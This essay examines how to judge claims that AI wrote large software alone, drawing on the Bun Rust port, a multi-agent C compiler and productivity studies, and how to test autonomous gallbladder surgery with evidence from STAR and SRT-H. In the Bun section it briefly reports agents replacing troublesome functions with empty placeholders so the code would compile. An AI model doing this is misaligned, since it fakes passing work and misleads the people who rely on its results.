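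MirrorCode doesn't grade design, so a program that nobody could maintain would pass if its output were right. SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI measure quality separately, and poor quality lowers the main score only if it causes later tests to fail.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of all these tests. The people who wrote gotree, Lua and the upgraded projects succeeded in the end, but they took as long as they needed, released versions with bugs and fixed them when users complained. To set a human baseline, researchers would have to give programmers the same specification and a realistic amount of time, then count how many passed the same hidden tests on their first submission.

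## Coding: judging a large program that AI has written

Marcus asks for an AI that can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which is a higher standard than the people who wrote gotree and Lua met. A tester can keep the required length and the starting point, which is a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert, but needs to define "bug-free" and "reliably" in ways that can be checked.

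### Why testing can't show that a program is bug-free

A test runs a program on one input and checks the result. Even a tiny program can have too many inputs to try them all. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing every pair would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. In a clinic's booking system, the result also depends on what is already in the database and the order in which people click.

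Random testing can only put an upper limit on how often the clinic will meet a fault. If a million randomly chosen bookings go through without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million. This doesn't limit how many faults the program contains, because the tests could easily miss one that appears only when two receptionists cancel the same appointment in the same second.

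Someone also has to decide what counts as a bug. If the manager never mentioned cancelled appointments and the program sends reminders for them, it matches her description but annoys her patients. A reasonable rule is to count this as a bug if a competent programmer would have asked her about cancelled appointments.

### What to measure instead

Formal proof comes closest to what Marcus asked for. A programmer states mathematically what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every possible input. But the manager couldn't tell whether several pages of logic described the system she wanted. Narrower guarantees are easier to get. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for example, rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes, but it can't check whether reminders go to the right patients.

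For most programs, the practical alternative is to count the faults that people find over a fixed period of use. Programmers often express this as defect density:

defect density = confirmed faults ÷ thousands of lines of code

Measuring faults per line makes a program look better if it is padded with unnecessary code. Suppose programmers write the booking system in 10,000 lines with 10 faults, and an AI writes it in 23,000 lines with 15. The AI's program has fewer faults per thousand lines (0.65 compared with 1), but it gives the clinic 50% more faults. When two programs do the same job, it is fairer to compare their total faults.

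The tester should count security faults separately, because receptionists rarely come across them and a single fault that exposes patient records matters more than many misaligned buttons. The tester could hire specialists to attack both programs for the same number of days.

A tester can also measure how long later changes take by having programmers who have never seen either version make the same changes to both. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment of this kind, which found no penalty when new developers extended code that people had written with AI help. That result may not hold for code that AI wrote alone.

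### How many faults to expect in 10,000 lines

The human fault rate should come from people building the same program, because counts depend heavily on how many users a program has and what its developers record. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how much the recording matters. Its version 1.3.14 had 535,496 lines in the language Zig, leaving out comments. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the next version fixed 128 bugs still present in that one:

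128 ÷ 535 ≈ 0.24 known faults per thousand lines

That would be 2.4 faults per 10,000 lines. But according to Bun's release notes, the same new version fixed over 2,900 issues, which would be 54 per 10,000 lines. "Issues" can include duplicates and missing features, while the 128 leaves out bugs that nobody had yet found or fixed. Bun may not be a purely human baseline, since its developers may have used AI on recent versions. The line count also omits Bun's C++, which makes up about a fifth of its code.

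Even at the lower rate of 0.24 faults per thousand lines, a 10,000-line program would have no known faults about 9% of the time (e^−2.4) if faults occur independently, so one clean program is weak evidence. Showing a rate below 0.24 would take about 12,500 lines without a fault. An AI with half the human fault rate would need about 110,000 lines, or eleven programs, for an 80% chance of a significant result, using the same calculation as for the robotaxi mileages.

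### A usable pass mark

Marcus's criterion could then become the following test:

1. Somebody who can't program describes what they need and answers questions. The AI gets no earlier version of the program and no tests.
2. The AI writes more than 10,000 lines, not counting libraries, tests and comments. Nobody edits the code or guides the work.
3. Professional programmers build the same program for the same person.
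4. Similar groups use the two programs for a year. Reviewers who don't know which is which judge every reported fault, and specialists attack both.
5. Other programmers make the same set of changes to each.
6. The AI passes if its program does no worse than the human one on serious faults, security faults and the time needed for changes, within margins fixed in advance.

To check that the AI succeeds "reliably", the tester repeats the test with different programs. Marcus and Brundage accept 20 successes out of 20 for their proof task, which shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 86%. Hiring twenty human teams would be expensive, but a company could start with programs it already planned to commission.

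### Two documented projects

In May 2026 Sumner used AI to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. Three months earlier Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used 16 AI agents to write a C compiler, which he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so both accounts come from employees of the company that made the models.

| | Bun port | C compiler |
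|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Specification | The Zig program and a guide to translating it | A list of requirements, including compatibility with the established compiler GCC |
| Existing tests | About 60,000, making 1.4 million checks | Public compiler test suites, open-source programs and GCC itself |
| Human supervision | One engineer watched and adjusted the process for most of 11 days | One researcher built the tests and tools, but didn't direct the agents |
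| Size | About 780,000 lines by July | 100,000 lines |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 before the merge, at list prices | Just under $20,000 |
| Known faults | 19 things that had worked before broke; all fixed by July | Needs GCC for some steps, fails on some programs, produces slow code |
| Afterwards | In commercial use | Source code published; not a replacement for GCC |

### The Bun port

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. At peak, about 64 agents were running at once.

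He rarely corrected code by hand, but he changed the agents' instructions whenever he found a problem with how they worked. Early on, agents overwrote each other's files. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. An AI working for the clinic manager would have to notice such problems itself.

Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after it had passed every test on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The 19 faults still emerged afterwards. One involved a file that the Zig code registered inside a check that always runs. The AI used a Rust check that looks the same but runs only in the version developers use for debugging. In the released version, the file was never registered and page reloading broke in some projects. In another fault, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored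 filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded.

Nineteen faults in 535,496 translated lines is 0.035 per thousand lines, about a seventh of the lower rate for the old version. The two rates aren't comparable, because the 19 don't include faults the port inherited from the Zig code, and new faults had less than two months to appear.

Security is harder to judge. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a weekly change summary, reports 36 security issues patched in the week of the merge, but some of them may be older than the port. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's memory guarantees don't fully apply.

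The new version has held up in serious use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the new version number in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. Prisma, which hosts applications, had found that the old version could leave database queries waiting forever after a pause. It told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly. Sumner's notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, list 202 more fixed issues but don't separate faults introduced by the port from older ones.

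Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the port is a remarkable result. It doesn't meet Marcus's criterion, because the AI started from a finished program and the program's creator supervised the work.

### The C compiler

Carlini's project is closer to writing something new. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so they didn't assemble the compiler from existing packages. They chose their own tasks and worked for two weeks. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

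The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is warranted. Carlini, who ran the project, says most of his effort went into tests and feedback for the agents. When new features kept breaking old ones, he built a system that checked every change. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same kernel bug, he had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. This let different agents find different bugs.

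That method needs a compiler that already works. The clinic has no correct booking system to swap parts with.

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but Carlini lists serious gaps. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a small piece of code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. Even at the compiler's best setting, its code is less efficient than GCC's with optimization turned off.

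Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limits and often broke something else, which suggests the program would be hard to change later. But Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. The compiler is ten times the size Marcus asked for, but its developer says it is far from bug-free. Newer models might do better.

### Why a port is easier than a new product

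A port starts after people have made the hard decisions. Bun's Zig code already determined what every command should do, including in odd cases that no description would mention. If an agent was unsure, it could check the original code, which MirrorCode's agents can't do.

The tests were also independent of the AI. People had written them over the years in response to bug reports, and because they were in TypeScript, they could test either version. An AI that writes a new product usually writes the tests too, and can build the same misunderstanding into both.

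Porting a program is also easy to divide up. Agents can translate hundreds of files at once, and a reviewer can compare the old and new versions side by side. In a new product, someone first has to decide what the files should be. These advantages would help human programmers too, so an AI's port should be compared with ports done by humans.

### Does more code mean more working software?

People who report on single projects choose which ones to report. Two large studies of ordinary development cover a broader range of work, though mostly by people working with AI.

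He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer each month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

Other things changed over those months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the usage level of April 2026. Other methods gave average effects of about 14% to 42% over the whole period after adoption. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the codebase and 12% in parts begun before 2022, though the 12% could be chance. The result for older code matters for a test that includes maintenance, because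 most working software is old.

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which they left written comments fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, so pull requests merged in 2026 had often passed different checks from those merged in 2024.

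The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues didn't measure defects or outages. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold and new-feature requests 2.1-fold, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI introduced.

The drop in human review may not be universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in public AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

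Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI tools affect what developers release as well as how much they code. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Use of all three generations of tools raised commits, or recorded code changes, by 180%, but raised releases by only 30%.

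The 180% increase in commits includes changes by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, but the 30% increase in releases doesn't include their work. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, which is a fairer comparison but still far more than the increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Each release might also contain more than before, in which case 30% understates the gain.

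The number of new apps also rose in several large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four the researchers examined. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them.

### A checklist for claims that AI wrote a large system alone

- **Starting point.** Did the AI get a description from a non-expert, a detailed specification or a finished program to copy?
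- **Tests.** Who wrote them, could the AI see or change them, and did it have a correct program to compare with?
- **New code.** How many lines remain after removing libraries, tests and comments, and which jobs does the program pass to other software, as the C compiler does with GCC?
- **Human work.** How many hours did people spend writing instructions, repairing the process and designing tests, and how expert were they?
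- **Attempts.** How many earlier runs failed? Carlini had tried the compiler with several earlier models, and the $20,000 covers only the last one.
- **Use.** How many people have relied on the program, for how long, and what serious faults and security holes have they found?
- **Changes.** Has anyone outside the project added a feature, and how long did it take compared with similar human code?
- **Evidence.** Can outsiders inspect the code, its history and the AI's logs, or does the claim rest on the developer's word?

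## Surgery: what an unassisted operation would have to show

Surgeons directly control most surgical robots, so a claim that a robot operated alone needs the same check for human help as a claim that AI wrote a program alone. With the widely used da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hands. Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery* that over 4,000 robots were in daily use, fully controlled by skilled surgeons.

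News reports can blur the difference between unassisted and remotely controlled surgery. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes two humanoid robots as finishing an operation on a large animal "solo", but surgeons controlled both remotely.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The bone-milling example below comes from a later review.

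| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Remote-controlled instruments that scale down hand movements |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or limits movement while the surgeon keeps continuous control | A "virtual fixture" that keeps a tool within set limits |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs one task that the surgeon starts | The surgeon marks where the stitches should go, and the robot sews |
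| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the surgeon to choose or approve | A robot that plans and mills bone for a new knee |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises | A "robotic resident", equivalent to a surgeon in training |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A "robotic surgeon", which the paper called science fiction |

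The robots on the market are near the bottom of this scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023. It put 42 (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. An October 2026 review, *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, still places most robots in clinical use at the lower levels.

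The level numbers are hard to compare because researchers assign them differently. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1, the lowest level on their scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate bone-milling robots at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues rate them at Level 3. Gumbs and colleagues also argue that a pacemaker effectively works at Level 5, since it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician. A high level therefore doesn't mean the work is difficult.

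A useful way to assess a surgical robot's autonomy is to ask who does each part of the job. An international technical report, described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, divides autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot generates a plan and executes it, but the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutting. In an unassisted operation, the AI would have to do all four tasks.

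### What counts as unassisted

Gallbladder removal is a good test case because it is one of the most common abdominal operations. The surgeon usually makes a few small cuts, inflates the abdomen with gas and inserts a camera and long instruments. The surgeon then clears the tissue around the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, clips and cuts both, and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

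The worst common mistake in gallbladder removal is to cut or clip the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, after mistaking it for the gallbladder's own duct. If the anatomy is unclear, the surgeon can take an X-ray of the ducts, leave part of the gallbladder behind or switch to open surgery through a larger cut. An AI would need to perform the usual steps and also recognise when to use one of these options.

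No human surgeon does all this without help. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists anaesthetists, nurses, trainees and physician assistants as members of the team, and notes that surgeons also rely on radiologists and pathologists during operations. A fair rule would allow the AI any help that a human surgeon gets from the rest of the team, but no help with the surgeon's own job.

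| Part of the patient's care | Help that is acceptable | Help that disqualifies the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients | Doctors refer patients under rules fixed in advance | A surgeon removes difficult cases after seeing the scans |
| Anaesthesia | An anaesthetist gives it and manages breathing and blood pressure | None, unless the claim covers anaesthesia too |
| Placing instruments | Staff position the robot and clean the skin | A surgeon chooses the entry points or inserts the instruments |
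| Changing tools | A nurse attaches the tool the AI requests | A nurse decides which tool comes next |
| Supervising | A surgeon watches in silence | A surgeon identifies the duct or approves the cut |
| Taking over | None | A surgeon completes any part of the operation |
| Aftercare | Nurses give routine care and report symptoms | A surgeon diagnoses a leak or decides to operate again |

A developer could reasonably make a narrower claim, such as "the AI completed the operation after a surgeon inserted the instruments". That would be an important achievement, but it would not be unassisted surgery. The rule on tools is stricter than ordinary practice, in which experienced nurses often anticipate what a surgeon will want. In a test, a nurse who did this could reveal the next step to the AI.

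A surgeon who is unsure may also ask a colleague to look. If the AI does the same, testers should record the request and not count the operation as unassisted. They should also record how often surgeons ask, since an AI that seeks advice as rarely as an experienced surgeon may still be very useful.

### How often human surgeons cause harm

Wong, Wadhawan and colleagues, in *30-day Morbidity and Mortality After Cholecystectomy for Benign Gallbladder Disease (AMBROSE)*, followed 21,706 patients who had their gallbladders removed in 57 countries in the first half of 2022.

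| Outcome | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication within 30 days | 1,738 | 8.0% |
| Major complication within 30 days | 564 | 2.6% |
| Death within 30 days | 83 | 0.4% |
| Bile leak | 278 | 1.3% |
| Severe bile duct injury | 48 | 0.2% |
| Switch from keyhole to open surgery | 655 | 3.0% |

The 3.0% includes people whose surgeons planned open surgery from the start. Of the operations that began as keyhole surgery, 3.2% were converted to open surgery. Almost half of these conversions happened because the surgeon couldn't make progress, about a quarter because scar tissue had stuck organs together, and 8.3% because of bleeding. Only 1.9% followed a bile duct injury. Converting is often a sensible way to avoid harm, so a low conversion rate is not always good.

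Results also depend heavily on the patients. The complication rate was 4.4% for planned operations and 14.6% for emergencies. A robot that took only planned cases could have twice the surgeons' complication rate for those cases and still look about as safe as the surgeons, whose average across planned and emergency cases was 8.0%.

Published duct injury rates vary even more because researchers define the injury differently. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists a British study that found a rate of 0.09%, counting only injuries that needed reconstruction, and two American studies that found 0.12% and 2.57%. According to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, major injuries occur in 0.1% of planned keyhole operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, while the rates for all duct injuries are 0.4% and 0.8%. The testers must therefore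 use the same definition for the AI and the human surgeons.

They also have to choose whether to compare the AI with surgeons who hold the instruments or surgeons who control a robot. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found bile duct injuries in 0.72% of robot-assisted gallbladder removals and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. The ratio was about three to one among low-, medium- and high-risk patients, so differences in measured risk don't explain it. Surgeons' inexperience with robots might. An AI that only matched surgeons using robots could cause about three times as many injuries as ordinary keyhole surgery. Ordinary keyhole surgery is the better baseline because patients need to know how the AI compares with the best treatment they could otherwise have.

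Duct injuries should have a separate limit because their effects can last for years. SAGES's *Safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline* describes repeated procedures and hospital stays, and cites a study in which long-term mortality was more than 8.8 times the expected rate. Some injuries are also discovered late, so a trial needs to follow patients for longer than 30 days.

### From plastic models to patients

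Developers usually begin with simulations and plastic models, where they can repeat the same task thousands of times. A model can show whether the robot reaches the right place and applies a clip. But it is a poor test of how the robot handles surprises, because the developer built the model and knows what it contains.

The next stage is ex vivo testing, on tissue removed from the body, such as a pig's liver with the gallbladder attached. Real tissue stretches, tears and varies from one animal to another. But once removed, it doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and organs from healthy pigs lack the inflammation that often makes operations on people difficult. SRT-H, an experimental system, has operated on pig gallbladders ex vivo.

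Living animals also bleed, which can hide the duct within seconds, and breathe, which keeps the target moving. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that autonomy will arrive first in operations on rigid anatomy, such as joint replacement, and more gradually where tissue deforms and bleeds and decisions are complex. Researchers can also stage emergencies in anaesthetised animals, for example by opening a small vessel or cutting power to one of the robot's arms.

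Animal tests can't establish a low injury rate. Thirty operations without a duct injury would still leave an upper bound of about 10% on the rate. Research animals are also mostly young and healthy, whereas patients may have scars from earlier surgery, thick layers of fat or ducts that join in unusual places. In AMBROSE, 64% of the emergency patients had an inflamed gallbladder.

Before the robot operates on patients, testers can run its software on recordings of human operations and have it mark what it would clip. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists software that marks safe and dangerous areas for cutting during gallbladder removal. Using recordings tests recognition on thousands of patients without risk to any of them. But in a recording, a human surgeon has already exposed the duct, and an AI that did its own cutting might never get such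 a clear view.

In the first operations on patients, a surgeon watches and can take over at any moment. Independent reviewers have to judge each takeover, and an injury that the surgeon prevented counts against the AI. Before applying a clip, the robot should log which structure it has identified, to help the reviewers.

Hospitals should randomly assign patients to the AI or a surgeon only after that. The AI's results must include every patient assigned to it, even those whose operations a surgeon finished. Otherwise, handing difficult cases to a surgeon could improve the AI's record. The trial should also include ordinary hospitals, because staff at the developer's site know the robot's weaknesses and may work around them.

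*The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review, warns that success in single-task experiments doesn't show that a system can manage a whole operation or patient. It also recommends comparative evaluation and long-term monitoring, since even a large trial may miss rare failures.

### How many operations are enough

If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, the rule of three gives the number of injury-free operations the AI would need:

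3 ÷ 0.003 = 1,000

An AI system operating unassisted would have to complete about 1,000 operations without causing an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its injury rate is no higher than 0.3%. If one injury occurs, the total rises to about 1,580, provided that the trial plan allowed for one. These totals also depend on which human injury rate the testers choose for comparison.

| Human baseline | Injury rate | Injury-free operations needed |
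|---|---|---|
| British study, injuries needing reconstruction | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| Major injuries, planned surgery | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Severe injuries, AMBROSE | 0.22% | 1,360 |
| Major injuries, emergency surgery | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Surgeons using robots | 0.72% | 420 |

The 1,000 figure therefore suits a trial of emergency patients. A trial of planned operations, which a developer would probably run first, needs about three times as many.

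This calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly and that the AI's patients resemble those in the human studies. A randomised trial avoids both assumptions but needs far more patients. Suppose the true injury rate is 0.3% for both the AI and the surgeons, and the non-inferiority margin is 0.3 percentage points. The trial would need about 5,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of success. Even then, success would show only that the AI's injury rate is less than double the surgeons' rate. With a margin of 0.1 points, each group would need about 47,000 patients.

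In AMBROSE, 395 groups of surgeons averaged 55 operations each in six months. At that pace, ten sites could complete 1,000 operations in about 11 months, while a randomised trial of 10,400 patients would need about 95 sites for a year. The developer would have to leave the software unchanged throughout, because a substantial update would restart the count.

Measuring more common outcomes takes fewer patients. A thousand operations would be enough to estimate a complication rate near 8% to within about 1.7 percentage points, which would reveal a large difference from human surgeons.

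### Ethics and law

A supervising surgeon who sees the robot about to cut the wrong duct has to stop it, so researchers can't directly observe what the robot would do unsupervised. They could relax supervision in stages, as happens with a surgeon in training. The supervisor would at first watch every movement, then wait in the next room, and finally remain on call in the building. Each stage would need its own results, because help from the next room may arrive too late for a serious bleed.

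Random assignment is ethical only if doctors are unsure which treatment is better. That condition is hard to meet when surgeons already avoid severe duct injury in about 99.8% of operations. Patients would have to know that the surgeon might not intervene in time, and be free to choose a human surgeon without losing their place in the queue.

The trial also needs a rule for stopping early. Suppose it pauses if two duct injuries occur in the first 100 operations. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.3% would trigger the pause about 4% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would trigger it about 80% of the time. The rule protects patients well against a very dangerous robot, but it would usually miss one twice as dangerous as a surgeon.

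Existing regulation doesn't fit a robot surgeon well. As Yang and colleagues explain, the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a Level 5 robot would involve both. They suggest that the FDA could certify the design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

Most surgical robots reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots they reviewed. Such evidence may be acceptable when a surgeon controls every movement, but it would be a poor basis for approving a robot that decides where to cut. Lee and colleagues report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots may need the FDA's strictest form of approval. An older industry survey that Yang and colleagues cite put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $94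 million with that form of approval and $31 million by the usual route.

Gumbs and colleagues say European law has a different gap because it assumes that a device stays the same after certification, whereas AI software may keep changing. They cite a proposal to license autonomous clinical AI and reassess it continuously.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for an injury. Today the surgeon, or sometimes the anaesthetist, is ultimately responsible for the patient, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that AI could leave a team unsure who is in charge. Before the first operation, the trial's sponsor should decide who can halt it, who treats an injured patient and who pays compensation. *The robotic PIANO* similarly recommends naming an accountable supervisor for each automated function.

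The case for accepting some risk is strongest where surgeons are scarce. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimate that 143.1 million needed operations go undone each year. For some of those patients the alternative to a robot is no operation, so even a robot somewhat worse than a surgeon could help them. But a hospital without a surgeon has nobody to take over when the robot fails. So developers would first have to show that the robot works safely where a surgeon can take over, then test it again with the equipment, staff and patients of the hospitals that need it.

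## Surgery: what autonomous systems have done

None of the main experiments in autonomous soft-tissue surgery has involved a patient, and the largest covered eight pig gallbladders. Showing that a robot injures the bile duct no more often than surgeons do would take a thousand or more injury-free operations. The experiments do show which parts of an operation a robot can already perform and how much people still have to do.

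| System | What the robot did | Subjects | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Sewed two ends of intestine together | 4 live pigs | More even stitches than expert surgeons | Journal paper |
| SRT-H, July 2025 | Clipped and cut the two tubes leading to the gallbladder | 8 pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 of 8 | Journal paper |
| Hong Kong system, August 2025 | Held tissue aside, picked up gauze, clipped a vessel | A live animal | Completed the tests | Journal paper |
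| MedBot's Toumai, December 2025 | Clamped and cut a bile duct | 1 live pig | Completed | Company statement |
| Seoul system, September 2026 | Grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix | 4 live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Preprint |

### STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two ends of intestine together. An early version did this in living pigs, and a later one did it by keyhole surgery in 2022. In four pigs, its needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch depth were more consistent than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review.

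STAR needed a good deal of preparation. It used a special endoscope (a camera on a tube) that tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, which classes STAR as Level 3, or conditional autonomy, explains that a person also had to approve its plan before it started sewing.

A robot may also need many retries to produce consistent stitches. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in tests on live animals, so about one in three took more than one attempt.

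### How SRT-H works

Engineers designed STAR's planning by hand. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who developed STAR, then worked on a system that learns from demonstrations instead. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) reports tests of this system on gallbladder removal. The system controls a da Vinci robot with small cameras added to its instruments.

SRT-H uses two AI models. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, describes how they work together:

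1. Every three seconds, the high-level model receives the five most recent images from the endoscope. It gives the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct a mistake. If so, it chooses a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. The low-level model receives one of these two instructions, along with the camera images, and generates about two seconds of movement.
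4. The robot carries out the movement and the cycle repeats.

Both models learned by imitating recordings of people controlling the robot. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations totalling about 20 hours. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, made the recordings. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover.

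The 18,000 demonstrations came from only 34 gallbladders, or more than 500 per gallbladder. To reuse the tissue, the assistants practised with clips that didn't lock and closed the scissors only partway, then made the real cut at the end. The training data therefore covered many movements but a fairly small range of anatomy.

### What SRT-H did and what people did

Kim and colleagues ran SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 steps on each one, and nobody intervened in its movements.

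Many of the 17 steps are repeats. In nine of them, the robot grasps the gallbladder once, places three clips on each of two tubes and cuts each tube between the clips. In the other eight, the instrument returns to a starting position and waits for a new clip or a change of tool.

In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger said that gallbladder surgery has three large parts and that SRT-H did the middle one, the precise clipping and cutting. Someone first has to clear the tissue around the duct and artery, so much of the judgement that prevents a bile duct injury comes before SRT-H starts.

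People did that dissection in the training data. The researchers also excluded about 10% of the tissues because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct, and kept only those with two separable tubes. If they chose the eight test gallbladders in the same way, SRT-H was never tested on the kind of anatomy that can mislead a surgeon. For the training recordings, a third robot arm held each gallbladder nearly upright, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out.

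During the test, the robot paused while people loaded clips and changed tools, which a nurse would do for a surgeon. Dissection, however, is part of the surgeon's own job. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", although ZME Science presented the experiment as a full operation with zero help from humans.

The robot was compared with only one expert surgeon, who did the same steps. The robot took nearly 41% longer but moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance. Krieger says his team ran the robot slowly so that somebody could intervene if necessary, so the difference in speed may not mean much. For this comparison, the researchers altered the robot's instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon could use the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured movement and can't show whose clips would have held better or whose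 patients would have had fewer complications.

### What eight successes can show

A perfect score on eight gallbladders is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*^8. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out values of *p* that would produce such a run less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower end satisfies:

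*p*^8 = 0.025

*p* ≈ 0.63

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 63%, or more than one failure in three. The one-sided calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower bound of 69%, only slightly higher. A robot that completed each of the 17 steps 97.3% of the time could still have an overall success rate of 63%.

Steps on the same gallbladder are not independent, because they share the same anatomy, camera position and preparation. The rule of three requires independent trials, so it can't be applied to the 136 successful steps (17 on each of eight gallbladders) to conclude that the failure rate per step is below about 2.2%.

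*EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robot that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes, handles this problem well. The study included 231 attempts across all conditions but used only six windpipes. It treats each windpipe as an independent unit and further attempts on the same one as technical repetitions. By that standard, SRT-H has eight independent results.

During those eight runs, SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, or roughly 48 times in all, according to ZME Science. Videos on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot missing the gallbladder when trying to grasp it, overshooting with a clip, and starting to clip both tubes together before correcting itself.

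This ability to recover is probably the most important advance over earlier systems. The high-level model predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time but chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. Because the model gives a new instruction every three seconds, the robot can often recover from a bad one. But it can't undo a cut, and cutting the wrong tube is the most serious mistake.

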